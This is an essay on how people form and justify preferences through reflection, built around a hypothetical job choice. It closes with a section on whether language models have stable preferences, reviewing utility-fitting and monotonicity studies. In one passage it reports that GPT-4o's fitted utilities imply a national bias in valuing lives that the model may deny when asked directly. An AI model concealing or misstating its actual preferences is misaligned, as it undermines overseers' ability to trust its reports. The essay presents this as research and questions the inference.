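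Henry Richardson developed this idea into a theory of practical reasoning in 1994. On his account, you specify an end by adding detail about what would achieve it and when, where or how, so that anything that achieves the specific version also achieves the original. You then check whether the specific version fits with your other ends. Richardson thought this could resolve conflicts between ends without a common scale for measuring them.

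"Meaningful work" is vague enough to need this treatment. Nora might decide that, for her, it means caring for people face to face. The hospice's score for meaning might then rise from 7 to 9 and the insurer's fall from 3 to 2. Or she might decide it means making a difference nobody else would have made. If the hospice has fifty good applicants, while the insurer would let her redesign how it treats dying customers, the hospice's score might stay at 7 and the insurer's rise to 5.

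| What she means by "meaningful" | Weight on pay | Hospice | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring for people face to face | 0.4 | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| Caring for people face to face | 0.6 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Making a difference nobody else would | 0.4 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Making a difference nobody else would | 0.6 | 4.6 | 6.2 |

In the first case the hospice ranks higher at every weight she accepts, and in the second the insurer does. Either way she forms a preference without deciding how much pay matters. If her original idea of meaningful work was vague enough to allow both versions, neither preference was implicit in it.

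She might choose whichever version suits the job she is already leaning towards. Richardson's requirement of fit gives her some protection against this. If she thinks meaningful work must be face to face, she should be prepared to say that her brother's medical research isn't meaningful in that sense, or else reconsider her view.

### Settling a trade-off

Nora could also keep her idea of meaningful work as it was and think about how much pay should count. One way to do this is to consider other choices that raise the same question. Suppose she compares teaching at a struggling school, which she scores 2 for pay and 6.5 for meaning, with a job in advertising, which she scores 7.5 for pay and 2 for meaning. With a weight of *w* on pay, the totals are:

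- Teaching: 2*w* + 6.5(1 − *w*) = 6.5 − 4.5*w*
- Advertising: 7.5*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 5.5*w*

The totals are equal when *w* is 0.45, and teaching scores higher at any lower weight. If Nora thinks it over and concludes that teaching would be better, she can no longer accept a weight of 0.45 or more. Her range shrinks from 0.4–0.6 to roughly 0.4–0.45.

This settles her original choice. The hospice already led at a weight of 0.4, and at 0.45 it scores 5.2 against the insurer's 4.8. It also leads at every weight in between, so she now prefers the more meaningful job without having found an exact weight. Her preferences are still incomplete, though. If the insurer's job scored 0.6 higher on both measures, it would trail the hospice at 0.4 (5.2 against 5.4) and lead at 0.45 (5.4 against 5.2), and she would again have no preference.

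Nora has constructed this preference only if she had no earlier view about teaching and advertising and could have come to favor either. If she had always thought teaching was better, she has just worked out a consequence of her existing views, even though the arithmetic would be the same.

According to *An internalist approach to hard choices* (2024), a choice is hard when a person's desires have several dimensions and she regards more than one way of combining them as permissible. She resolves it by moderating the strength of those desires. Nora might think about what she wants the money for, realise that most of it would go on a bigger flat she doesn't much need, and find that she wants the salary less. On Nozick's account, she would give weights to reasons rather than adjust her desires. He added that a weight chosen in one decision serves as a tentative precedent for later ones, so if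 Nora put meaning first in one decision, she would need some explanation for ignoring it in the next.

### Committing to an option

Suppose Nora has done all this and still has no preference. Ruth Chang, who describes such options as "on a par", thinks Nora can still do more than toss a coin. Chang's *Do We Have Normative Powers?* discusses normative powers, which are capacities to create reasons by willing something or saying so. According to *An internalist approach to hard choices*, Chang thinks a person can use such a power only when the reasons the world provides have run out. Nora can then commit herself to the hospice, which gives her a new reason to choose it. She couldn't do this to justify taking a job that was clearly worse.

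In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, Chang takes romantic love as her main example and contrasts this sort of commitment with a promise. If you promise to feed a neighbour's cat, you have a reason to feed it because of an existing norm that people should keep promises. Chang argues that no norm of this kind can explain the reasons we have in committed relationships.

In Dietrich and List's terms, we could say that committing to a job adds a property to it. Nora is now comparing {meaningful, the job I have committed to} with {well paid}, and her weighing relation may rank these two sets.

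But by assumption, Nora has no more reason to commit to the hospice than to the insurer, so her initial commitment looks as arbitrary as a coin toss. It is also unclear why she couldn't cancel the new reason as easily as she created it. The best answer to the first worry is that commitments differ from coin tosses in what happens afterwards. If Nora takes the hospice job on a coin toss and the insurer repeats its offer a month later, she is back where she started. If she has committed to the hospice, she has a reason to turn the insurer down, and she may come to see the hospice's patients as her responsibility. Commitment is therefore more like reasoning in its effects than in how it begins. This does not settle whether a preference formed in this way has any special authority.

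### Thinking about the jobs instead of about herself

The philosopher Richard Moran argued in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that studying yourself is usually the wrong way to find out what you think. If someone asks whether you believe it will rain, you look at the sky, not into your own mind. Similarly, Nora answers "which job do I want?" by asking which job is more worth having, so she thinks about salaries and patients rather than reading her old diaries or tracking her mood for a month.

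Suppose Nora's diaries show that she has taken the better-paid option whenever she has had a choice. An observer could reasonably predict that she will join the insurer. Nora can see that this evidence is strong, but she still has to decide what to do. Moran's point is that if she treated the prediction as settling the question, she would be treating her own decision as something that was going to happen to her.

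This helps to explain how a person can know a preference that she has only just formed. If Nora concludes that the hospice is the better job for her, she has normally formed the preference in reaching that conclusion, so she doesn't need to look inside herself for it. The account doesn't cover every kind of want. People don't work out whether they are thirsty by considering the merits of water, and Nora may need to notice her mood sinking to learn that open-plan offices make her miserable.

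In the 1970s, Charles Taylor added that putting a value into words partly shapes it. Nora might start with a vague pull towards the hospice and describe it as wanting to be useful. That doesn't seem quite right, because she would be useful to the insurer too. She then tries saying that she wants to be with people when it is too late for them to pretend. If this strikes her as right, she may see the hospice more clearly as the place for her, and may also start to see her friendships differently. On Taylor's view, the new description brings out something that was already there but not fully formed until she found the words.

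Taylor thought such descriptions could still be wrong. Nora could flatter herself, or borrow a phrase from a film that has little to do with her. He also rejected the idea that people create their values just by choosing them. Sartre's student has a dilemma only because his mother and his country both already have a claim on him, and he can't get rid of either by deciding that it doesn't count.

### Reasons given for choices people never made

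So far we have taken Nora's reasons at face value. A sceptic would say that people's choices have causes they know nothing about, and that they find the reasons afterwards. In a 1977 study, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose between identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair furthest to the right, and then said they chose it because it was better made or felt nicer.

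In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues at Lund University showed 40 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, after the participant pointed to a face, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other one and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 20% of the swaps during the task and said afterwards that they had suspected another 13%. In the other swapped trials, they accepted a face they had turned down, an effect the researchers call choice blindness.

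The participants then chose from the same pairs again, this time with no swaps. When there had been no swap the first time, they picked the same face 93% of the time. After a swap they hadn't noticed, they picked their original choice only 44% of the time, so more than half the time they chose the face they had first rejected.

People can be misled even about their own moral views. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park how far they agreed with 12 moral statements. As people turned the first page, a strip of paper came off it, reversing the meaning of two statements. For example, someone who had agreed that the government should not be allowed to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that it should. When asked to explain their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and many argued coherently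 for the opposite of what they had said. People noticed more often when they had felt strongly about the statement, but even when their answer was at the very end of the scale, they missed the reversal about a third of the time.

If people can explain a choice they never made as fluently as one they did make, Nora's ability to give good reasons for choosing the hospice is very weak evidence that those reasons led to her choice.

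But people may notice more than they say. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran a computerized version with color photographs and measured people's pupils, which widen when something surprises them. The 41 participants objected to only 56% of the swaps at the time, but afterwards they correctly identified about five out of six of the swaps they had let pass. Their pupils had also widened during swaps they didn't mention. Ten people never objected, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Most of the ten admitted making up reasons for pictures they knew they hadn't chosen.

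This makes the early results less striking, but doesn't explain them away. When Grassi and colleagues used black-and-white faces, as in the original studies, participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they hadn't reported. The researchers also accept that their findings may not fully apply to experiments that use sleight of hand. And many of Johansson's participants preferred the wrong face in a later round, which they would have had little reason to do if they had known it was the wrong one.

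The evidence on political preferences is mixed. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered people's answers to a political survey during a Swedish election campaign, and participants detected no more than 22% of the changes. The experiment also shifted how some of them said they would vote. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no such shift in Argentina. Their participants were also less confident about altered answers than about genuine ones, even when they hadn't noticed the change.

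### Telling reasoning from rationalization

According to Dietrich and List, a person who rationalizes a choice after the fact pretends that good reasons motivated her when something else did. In their model, she cites properties that were not in her motivational state. We can't see anyone's motivational state, but we can change the conditions and see whether her preference changes.

One check is to change a fact that the reason depends on. Suppose Nora says she prefers the hospice because of the time she would spend with patients. If that is really her reason, she should at least waver when she learns that the job is now mostly paperwork. A rationalizer would be more likely to keep the preference and find another argument for it. The opposite check is to change something that shouldn't matter, such as which employer she talked to last. In the choice-blindness experiments, the reasons changed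 when the card did, as we would expect if people were fitting their reasons to the outcome.

It also helps to check whether the reason carries over to other choices, because a principle that disappears when the question changes probably had little influence on the original answer. If Nora settled on a weight below 0.45 for pay, she should also prefer teaching to advertising, whether we ask her to choose or to name a salary. The answers about road safety failed this kind of test, because people seemed to put lives first only when the task was to choose.

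Whether the reasons or the preference came first is a less reliable guide to whether someone was reasoning or rationalizing, because rationalization can also produce preferences. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) had 140 people answer a political survey on a tablet, which secretly moved two of their answers to the other side of the scale. Half the participants only had to confirm each answer, and the other half also had to explain it. Participants corrected about half of the changes. When they took the survey again a week later, their views had shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had explained them. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same result.

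These participants formed their new attitudes partly by giving reasons, as Taylor might have expected, but they started from a false belief about what they already thought. Some of the reasons may have been good and new to them. If so, an attitude that began as a rationalization could come to depend on those reasons, and the person might give it up if she learned that those reasons were mistaken. Nora's preference for the hospice could develop the same way. She might take the job because the recruiter happened to call on a good day, defend the decision to her friends, and a year later be staying for the reasons she gave them.

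## What makes a preference reached by reflection the right one

Suppose Nora has thought hard, guarded against rationalizing as well as she can, and come to prefer the hospice. If that preference were right just because it is hers, she could never have been wrong, even before she started thinking. Richard Chappell objects to a similar view of morality in *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006). He argues that if disapproving of something were enough to make it wrong for you, you could never make moral progress, and reflection would be pointless.

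A standard of correctness must therefore allow that Nora could be mistaken. Philosophers have tried to base one on what Nora would want if she were better informed, what her own values commit her to, what reason requires of everyone, or facts about value that don't depend on anyone's attitudes.

### What a better-informed Nora would want

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. People also fail to want things that would suit them, such as pineapple if they have never tasted it. Many philosophers conclude that what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she were improved in certain ways, usually by having more information. Subjectivists add that these improved desires make things good for her, rather than merely indicating what is good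 for her.

Writers disagree about what kind of reflection makes a preference the right one. Richard Brandt (1979) asked which desires would survive if a person repeatedly and vividly called the relevant facts to mind. Peter Railton (1986) asked what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual, less informed self to want. David Lewis (1989) asked what people would be disposed to value if they could imagine it as fully as possible. The attraction of all three accounts is that a person can be mistaken about what to want even though nobody else has authority over her. Suppose Nora wants a hospice job for the long conversations, but most of the patients are unconscious. She is mistaken by her own standards.

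David Enoch asked in 2005 what entitles a subjectivist to appeal to improved desires instead of actual ones. It makes sense to put a new battery in a watch because the correct time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the correct time, the watch would be right even with a flat battery. In the same way, Enoch argued, improving Nora's desires makes sense if there is already a fact about which job is better for her and better desires would track it. If her desires create that fact, her present desires should be enough. He suspected that subjectivists idealize desires only because actual desires give embarrassing results.

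Sobel replies that there is an independent fact to get right, but it concerns what the options are like, not how good they are. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, careful testers would have her cleanse her palate between flavours and would vary the order, and they need no opinion about which flavour she ought to like. If she wants something only because she misunderstands it, her desire is in a sense not for that thing as it really is. This seems a good answer to Enoch's question, although Enoch has published a rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

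Another way to avoid the question is to stick with actual desires and treat information as help in satisfying them. *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* (Jurjako, 2026) discusses Regan Reitsma's version of this proposal. A man wants a gin and tonic, but his glass contains something else. According to Reitsma, the man's actual desire for gin already explains why he shouldn't drink it, without appeal to an ideal self. Jurjako answers that calling an action "advisable" already means asking what someone better informed would advise. He also doubts that any desire is so basic that a person couldn't revise it on reflection.

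However, Sobel's reply justifies only as much idealization as an accurate forecast requires, and Nora's problem would remain even if her forecast were accurate. She could know exactly how an ordinary day in each job would feel and still accept any weight on pay from 0.4 to 0.6. Someone who tastes two ice creams usually finds that she likes one more, but a forecast of two careers doesn't include how much money to trade for meaning.

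Connie Rosati, in a 1995 article that Norlin (1995) reviewed, doubted that a fully informed adviser could speak for the person. A tactless woman's adviser would need empathy to understand how much her bluntness hurts her friends. If the woman herself has none, she may not care what this empathetic version of her wants, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would. Rosati also argued that the adviser may be impossible, because fully appreciating a sensitive life and an obtuse one takes two different sorts of person. Anyone able to appreciate both would be so changeable that she would have no character of her own on which to base a preference. Sobel had raised a related difficulty in 1994, that an adviser who had sampled many of your possible first kisses could no longer experience the next one as a first.

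Norlin points out that Rosati makes the adviser hard to imagine but doesn't prove that she couldn't exist. Rosati's objections also apply only if full information means knowing *everything* about the options. We could instead ask what the tactless woman would want if she knew all that she is capable of knowing. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, suggests counting a person's ideals among her motivations, so that if she wishes she were kinder, that wish helps determine what is good for her.

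Railton's version also helps because his adviser says what she wants for the actual person, not what she would do herself. Michael Smith illustrates the difference with a squash player who has lost badly and is furious. A calm version of him would shake his opponent's hand, but would advise the actual player, who might hit someone, to leave the court. This accounts for differences in temperament, but it doesn't explain why the player should listen to an adviser who has come to care about different things.

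### What her own values commit her to

Constructivists try to do without an independent standard. Southwood's *Constructivism About Reasons* explains the idea using a simple model that John Rawls described in 1971. If people place fair bets and nobody cheats, the money they end up with is fairly distributed, whoever wins. Nobody could have worked out the fair distribution in advance and checked the result against it. Rawls applied this thinking to social justice, and others have since extended it to everything people have reason to do.

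Sharon Street is the best-known constructivist of the second kind. In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* (2010), she replaces the fair procedure with what she calls the practical standpoint, the point of view of someone who already values things. A person's reasons for action are those that follow from that point of view, given the non-evaluative facts. Suppose someone thinks she absolutely must get to Rome at once, knows she can get there only by plane, and in full awareness sees no reason whatever to take a plane. Street thinks this is impossible, because seeing some reason to take the necessary means is part of thinking you must do something. So if the traveller doesn't know she has to fly, she has a reason to fly that she is unaware of. Street can therefore explain how people can be wrong about their reasons without appealing to an idealized self.

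Selim Berker's seminar handout *Applications in Metaethics* (2013) considers a case in which a person's values conflict. Beth has decided to eat a bowl of chili and is determined to live a long life, but she doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. Street would go by whichever judgment is more deeply Beth's, meaning the one she holds more strongly and that is more central to her other values. Berker objects that this rule is a substantive claim about how to settle conflicts, and doesn't follow from the bare idea of valuing something. Street defends the rule on the grounds that the question is about Beth's reasons, and Beth is, in an important sense, her deepest values.

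Berker also questions the simpler step in the Rome case. If Nora thinks that her brother must get to Rome, and he has to fly to get there, then from Nora's point of view he has a reason to fly, but it doesn't follow that he has one. Street therefore needs a further argument that a person's own point of view determines what reasons she has, even if it doesn't determine anyone else's.

Street's rule gives the right answer for Beth, who surely cares more about living than about lunch. It doesn't help Nora if pay and meaning are equally central to her. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* argues that when an agent's judgments conflict, Street seems to have to deny that the agent has any reason for any of her options. That would be odd in Nora's case, since she has excellent reasons for both jobs. A constructivist might answer that each of her partial rankings gives her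 a partial reason. But this would only give her back her reasons for each job, not rank the jobs.

### What reason demands of anyone

Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant, thinks that reasoning about what to do commits people to more than Street allows. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues roughly that people need reasons because they can step back from any desire and ask whether to act on it. They get these reasons from how they see themselves, for example as a daughter or a nurse. Nora could give up any one of these identities, but she would still need some identity, because any creature who reflects needs one. If she takes her identities to give her reasons, she must also value the humanity that makes her need them. Korsgaard then argues that Nora must value humanity in other people too.

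The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* calls the Kantian view the most ambitious kind of constructivism because it would make moral obligations hold for all rational beings, whatever their interests and desires. If the view is right, we could tell a contented torturer that he is making a mistake. On Street's view, we could say so only if his cruelty conflicted with something else he valued.

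Critics mostly attack the last step, because valuing my own humanity doesn't obviously commit me to valuing yours. Street denies that any substantive moral conclusion follows from valuing as such, and holds that a person's reasons depend on the values she happens to start with. Walden (2018), in *Practical Reason Not as Such*, looks for a middle position. A man who sees a line at a museum joins the end of it without weighing the benefits of queuing or seriously considering walking to the front. Walden compares such habits to the grammar of a language. Unlike reason itself, they vary between societies, but they also shape what a person considers in the first place, which an ordinary preference for one kind of tea doesn't do. He thinks constructivists could derive reasons from them as well. But it isn't obvious that Nora should trust such a habit just because it is deeply ingrained. If she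 grew up among people who would never discuss salary, she might do well to question that.

Even if Korsgaard's argument succeeds, it probably doesn't settle Nora's choice. Respect for humanity would rule out selling worthless policies to frightened widows, but it would allow both selling honest insurance and caring for the dying.

### Reasons that reflection discovers

Realists such as Enoch and Derek Parfit believe that some things give people reasons regardless of anyone's attitudes. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains as everyone does, except that he doesn't care at all about those on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, though he has no false beliefs and isn't confused. Most people still feel that he has a strong reason to avoid the agony. If he does, that reason can't come from his present desires, however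 well informed they are.

Street has defended the man. As Chappell explains in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she also points out that the details matter. If the man's preferences change at midnight and he bitterly regrets the arrangement on Tuesday morning, his earlier selves are in conflict with his Tuesday self. That conflict might explain our sense that something has gone wrong.

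Jurjako also tries to answer another of Parfit's arguments. Subjectivists tell people to learn about the outcomes of a decision before they make it. Parfit thought this advice makes sense only if outcomes have features that give people reasons to want them, regardless of what they desire. Jurjako replies that the features may matter because of how the person would respond to them. This fits how people investigate. Nora might spend a day at the hospice to see whether she cares about what she finds there.

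Jurjako also finds realism puzzling because Parfit thought truths about reasons were necessary, like the truths of arithmetic, yet they are supposed to come with weights that fit the problems of particular people. Yifan Sun doesn't find this strange. He has a reason to call his mother when she is expecting him to and not when she is napping, and a realist can say that one general truth applies differently to the two situations. Jurjako then asks why Sun has a reason to call her and a stranger doesn't. Jurjako thinks the natural answer is that Sun cares about her, but a realist could answer that it is because she is his mother.

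Street's best-known objection to realism is based on evolution's strong influence on what people value. If there are independent truths about value, then either our ancestors' values matched them by luck, or natural selection favoured people who could detect them. Street finds both hard to believe.

Enoch argues for realism partly from how we should handle disagreement. Two friends who disagree about where to eat should compromise, but if they disagree about whether to beat a dog, the one who objects may refuse to. Enoch thinks this difference is hard to explain if both disputes are merely clashes of attitude. His opponents can reply that moral attitudes are of a special kind, though some philosophers find this too convenient. Either way, Nora's decision is more like the choice of restaurant. The arguments for realism are most persuasive about agony and cruelty, and a realist needn't think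 there is a fact about which of two good jobs is better. Raz thought that neither career in his example was better than the other.

### Reflective equilibrium

In practice, followers of all four views reason about values in much the same way. They start with judgments about particular cases and general principles, notice where these conflict, and revise one or the other until they agree. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. Nora might start with the principle that nobody should take a job mainly for the money. Then she remembers her father, who worked nights at a refinery so that his children could stay in school, and thinks he was right. She can change her mind about him or amend the principle to allow for people with dependants. If she amends it, she should check what it now implies for her, since she has no dependants.

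This process may be evidence of which values are right, or it may be what makes them right. A realist must treat it as evidence, just as a scientist treats a theory's fit with her observations as support for the theory. But observations support a theory only if they are fairly reliable, so a realist needs a reason to think that our judgments about cases are reliable too. The students' prices for wine and keyboards were orderly but arbitrary, so coherence alone isn't enough to show this.

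If reaching equilibrium makes the values right, their starting points needn't be accurate, because there is nothing for them to be accurate about. But people can balance principles and cases in many ways. Someone who prizes simplicity will discard awkward judgments that someone else would keep. In physics we can ask which balance has led to true theories, but it is much less clear why the same balance should be correct where there is no independent truth.

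### Two careful routes to opposite answers

The order in which a person reflects can also make a difference. Imagine that Nora, who still accepts any weight on pay from 0.4 to 0.6, sets herself two practice questions. One is the earlier choice between teaching and advertising, where teaching comes out ahead at weights below 0.45. The other is between a charity, which she scores 2 for pay and 7.5 for meaning, and a bank, which she scores 6.5 and 2. With a weight of *w* on pay, the totals are:

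- Charity: 2*w* + 7.5(1 − *w*) = 7.5 − 5.5*w*
- Bank: 6.5*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 4.5*w*

The charity is ahead at weights below 0.55. Now suppose that thinking about teaching reminds Nora of a teacher who changed her life, and she leans towards teaching. Thinking about the bank reminds her of her parents' unpaid bills, and she leans towards the bank. She can't keep both answers, because one requires a weight below 0.45 and the other a weight above 0.55. If she does as Nozick suggested and lets her first answer guide later ones, her ranking depends on where she began:

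| Question she takes first | Weights she then accepts | Answer to the other question | Job she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching or advertising | 0.4–0.45 | Charity | Hospice |
| Charity or bank | 0.55–0.6 | Advertising | Insurer |

She considers the same questions and the same memories either way. She could go back and reconsider her first answer, but then she would have to decide which of two equally strong leanings to give up, and she couldn't settle that by thinking more carefully.

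A realist would conclude that at least one of these routes led Nora to the wrong preference, unless neither job is better. An idealizer could accept both ideal Noras and hold that one option is better for the actual Nora only if both prefer it. This is the multi-utility representation again, with ideal selves in place of acceptable weights. Both ideal Noras prefer the improved hospice job to the original, so that ranking is correct for the actual Nora, but the hospice and insurer jobs stay unranked relative to each other. A Kantian would probably permit her to take either job.

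On Street's view, neither job ranks above the other from the standpoint Nora starts with. Once she has finished reflecting, her new judgments are part of her standpoint, and a ranking follows from them. This view fits the idea of a constructed preference better than the others do, but it comes close to making her right simply because she has made up her mind. She couldn't have been wrong to settle on 0.43, though she can still be wrong about what her new ranking implies, for example if she then accepts the advertising job.

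### Choosing which ideal self to obey

An idealizer who wants a single answer has to pick one of the many procedures Nora could go through. In a 2021 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that there is no satisfactory way to do this, even though he had long regarded the idealizing view as his best guess about the nature of value.

One approach is to pick a procedure without consulting Nora's attitudes. Full information is the obvious candidate, because a person who has it has learned everything the world could teach her. Carlsmith imagines such a version of himself, with a brain the size of a galaxy, which shows him its ideal world. Light moves in intricate patterns among tiny mirrored machines, computing something for which he has no concept. This other self tells him that it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith could create this world or one full of happy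 puppies, and his other self warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. He would agree if he had gone through the same process, but he still can't tell whether his other self sees something precious that he is missing or has become alien to him. Few people would let a galaxy-brained version of their dog decide whether to put the dog down, and it is hard to say why humans should be different.

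Full information wouldn't resolve Nora's conflict either. Subjectivists generally hold that facts alone can't tell a person what to want for its own sake. If so, it is unclear why *all* the facts should do better than some of them. An idealizer can add that the ideal Nora must be calm, empathetic and free of bias, but must then explain why a preference formed calmly is better than one formed in passion. Carlsmith thinks any such explanation will rely on a value judgment.

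The idealizer could settle these matters by using whichever procedure Nora actually favours. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a proposed goal for AI, relies partly on this idea, since it appeals to what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were. But Nora may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about the jobs. Asking her to settle that by reflecting in the best way is circular, because she is unsure which way is best. It is also unclear why her views about reflection should overrule her other views. If a woman wants her colleague to fail but wishes she didn't, she has two desires, and the idealizer needs a reason to favour the second. People can also be wrong about how to reflect, and some would choose a method that locked in their present opinions and kept them permanently ignorant.

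The objection that such people wouldn't choose that method if they were wiser is circular. It relies on the procedure an idealized Nora would favour, but we need a procedure to find out who the idealized Nora is. Requiring only that Nora endorse the procedure after going through it is far too weak a test, because a competent brainwasher could make her want only to make paperclips and believe that the brainwashing had shown her the truth. Adding more supervision doesn't help much either. If ten copies of Nora checked every step for a thousand years, we would still have to explain why ten copies were enough and who was checking them.

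Carlsmith allows that the procedures might converge, or agree on enough to be useful. Hardly any of his plausible ideal selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, so he can be confident that this would be a mistake for him. But he rejects the hope that an ideal self could tell a person what to value with the authority that realists give to independent facts. When a friend was distressed that his own ideal self might resemble Voldemort, Carlsmith replied that the friend could refuse to follow that self. On his view, ideal selves are advisers, and a person has to decide which to listen to, and at some point create her values instead of trying to match them to something.

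One worry is that a choice not governed by any standard is arbitrary. Carlsmith admits that he has no worked-out reply, though he expects such choices to differ from a donkey's choice between identical haystacks because the person is not indifferent. Chang's account of commitment faces the same worry. Carlsmith's argument still seriously weakens the case for seeking a single authoritative procedure, but it gives much less reason to doubt the modest practice of giving up a preference that would not survive any sensible form of reflection.

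### Insight and manipulation

Another of Carlsmith's examples is a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. You think of yourself as an altruist, and you learn that it would convert you too. Afterwards you would think it had enlightened you, but now it looks like brainwashing. An idealizer therefore has to decide whether your ideal self has read the novel.

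One test is to ask whether the same method could have persuaded you of anything. A hypnotic orator who could have persuaded you of either side of a question hasn't given you much insight into it. The attitude changes in the altered-survey experiments clearly fail this test, because the same trick could push people either way. The novel passes, because its content is what changes people's minds. But love of a home town also fails, since most people would have loved a different town if they had grown up there, and few regard that love as manipulation.

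Realists can at least explain the difference by saying that the novel gives insight if egoism is true. But this doesn't help a reader recognize it, since she will be convinced of egoism by the last page whether or not it is true.

Ordinary life produces similar cases. *Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) draws on L. A. Paul's account of transformative experiences, which change a person fundamentally and in ways that she can't fully imagine beforehand. Paul's best-known example is having a child. A year at the hospice might also transform Nora, leaving her caring far less about money, while a year at the insurer might leave her caring more. She can't perfectly predict either job without living through it, and by then the job may have changed the values she judges it by. She also can't decide by asking whether she would be glad afterwards, because she might be glad in both cases, as the convert to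 egoism would be.

Paul suggested that in such cases a person can choose by asking whether she wants to discover who she will become. This may help a couple deciding whether to have a child, if one option would reveal something new to them and the other would mostly continue the life they know. But Nora would learn something new about herself in either job.

These experiences may only bring out values that people had all along. Ammann replies that a change in values is genuine only if they could have developed differently, and that they often could have. A child who hates violence might become a pacifist, or might decide that only a strong state can keep the peace. Ammann also argues that people aren't born with a picture of everything they will meet, so they can't already have a view about all of it.

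Agnes Callard describes a more deliberate kind of change, which she calls aspiration. Someone who can't yet enjoy haute cuisine may work at learning to, because she suspects there is something in it worth enjoying. In the passages Ammann quotes, Callard writes of acting on an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". She calls a reason of this kind proleptic. Nora may feel that sitting with dying people has a value she can't yet appreciate, and take the hospice job partly to become someone who can.

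Some aspiring gourmets may just want pleasure and be learning a new way to get it, in which case their basic values haven't changed. We could test this by asking whether the aspiring gourmet would be equally happy with a pill that gave her the same amount of pleasure. If she would feel that she had missed the point, then she wanted something besides pleasure.

Aspiration is awkward for Street's view, because little follows from a value that a person barely has. Idealizers must say whether the ideal Nora has finished acquiring that value. Realists can explain aspiration most simply, by saying that Nora dimly perceives something that really is good. But people who join cults also start with a vague sense of something good, and work hard to feel what the older members feel.

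Still, unlike the reader of the novel, Nora guides the change herself and can stop partway. She can try the work for a month before resigning from anything, and keep friends who have nothing to do with it. She can also talk to nurses who left the hospice, because the ones who stayed will mostly tell her that they came to see what matters, and they would probably say so whether or not they were right.

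## Whether language models have preferences to read off

A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Researchers can ask it about the same two jobs a thousand times, because each new conversation can start with no trace of earlier ones. Nora would remember what she said before, so researchers can test for a stable ranking far more thoroughly in a model than in a person.

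### A utility function fitted to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models of the GPT-4o generation and earlier on 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They described two outcomes at a time, asked which the model would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

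They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and both variances are 1, the language model should choose x about 76% of the time.

The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

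"Utility Engineering" calculates from GPT-4o's fitted utilities that the model would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The paper also notes that GPT-4o may deny any such preference if asked outright. It treats the calculated rate as the hidden value, but, as in the gambling experiments, the disagreement alone doesn't show which answer to trust.

The study also provides little evidence about completeness. Mazeika and colleagues allow that an agent might have "preferential gaps", but their prompt gave the models no way to express one. They used decisiveness as a proxy, counting a model's preferences as closer to complete if it kept picking the same option. If a model always picked whichever option came first, each option would win half the time once they averaged the two orders, and the fitted utilities would make the model look indifferent.

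### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

A utility function that fits a fixed set of choices may fail to predict new ones. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) therefore tested what happens when one of the options gets slightly better or worse. They had Claude Opus 4.6 expand each of 146 statements from Mazeika and colleagues into a ladder of seven versions, with three worse than the original and three better. The instructions gave the example of a generator whose quality ranges from poor to excellent. GPT-5.5 then checked the ladders, and 46 failed, which left 100.

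The model then chose between each rung and each of the same 30 comparison statements 20 times, with the order reversed in half the trials. This gives a curve of seven win rates for every ladder and comparison statement, or 3,000 curves per model. The monotonicity score is the percentage of curves that never fall from one rung to the next. A curve of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% passes. If the fifth figure were 45%, the curve would fail, because the model would be choosing a better outcome less often than a worse one against the same comparison statement.

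Six models took the test both with and without reasoning, which means writing out intermediate steps before answering:

| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

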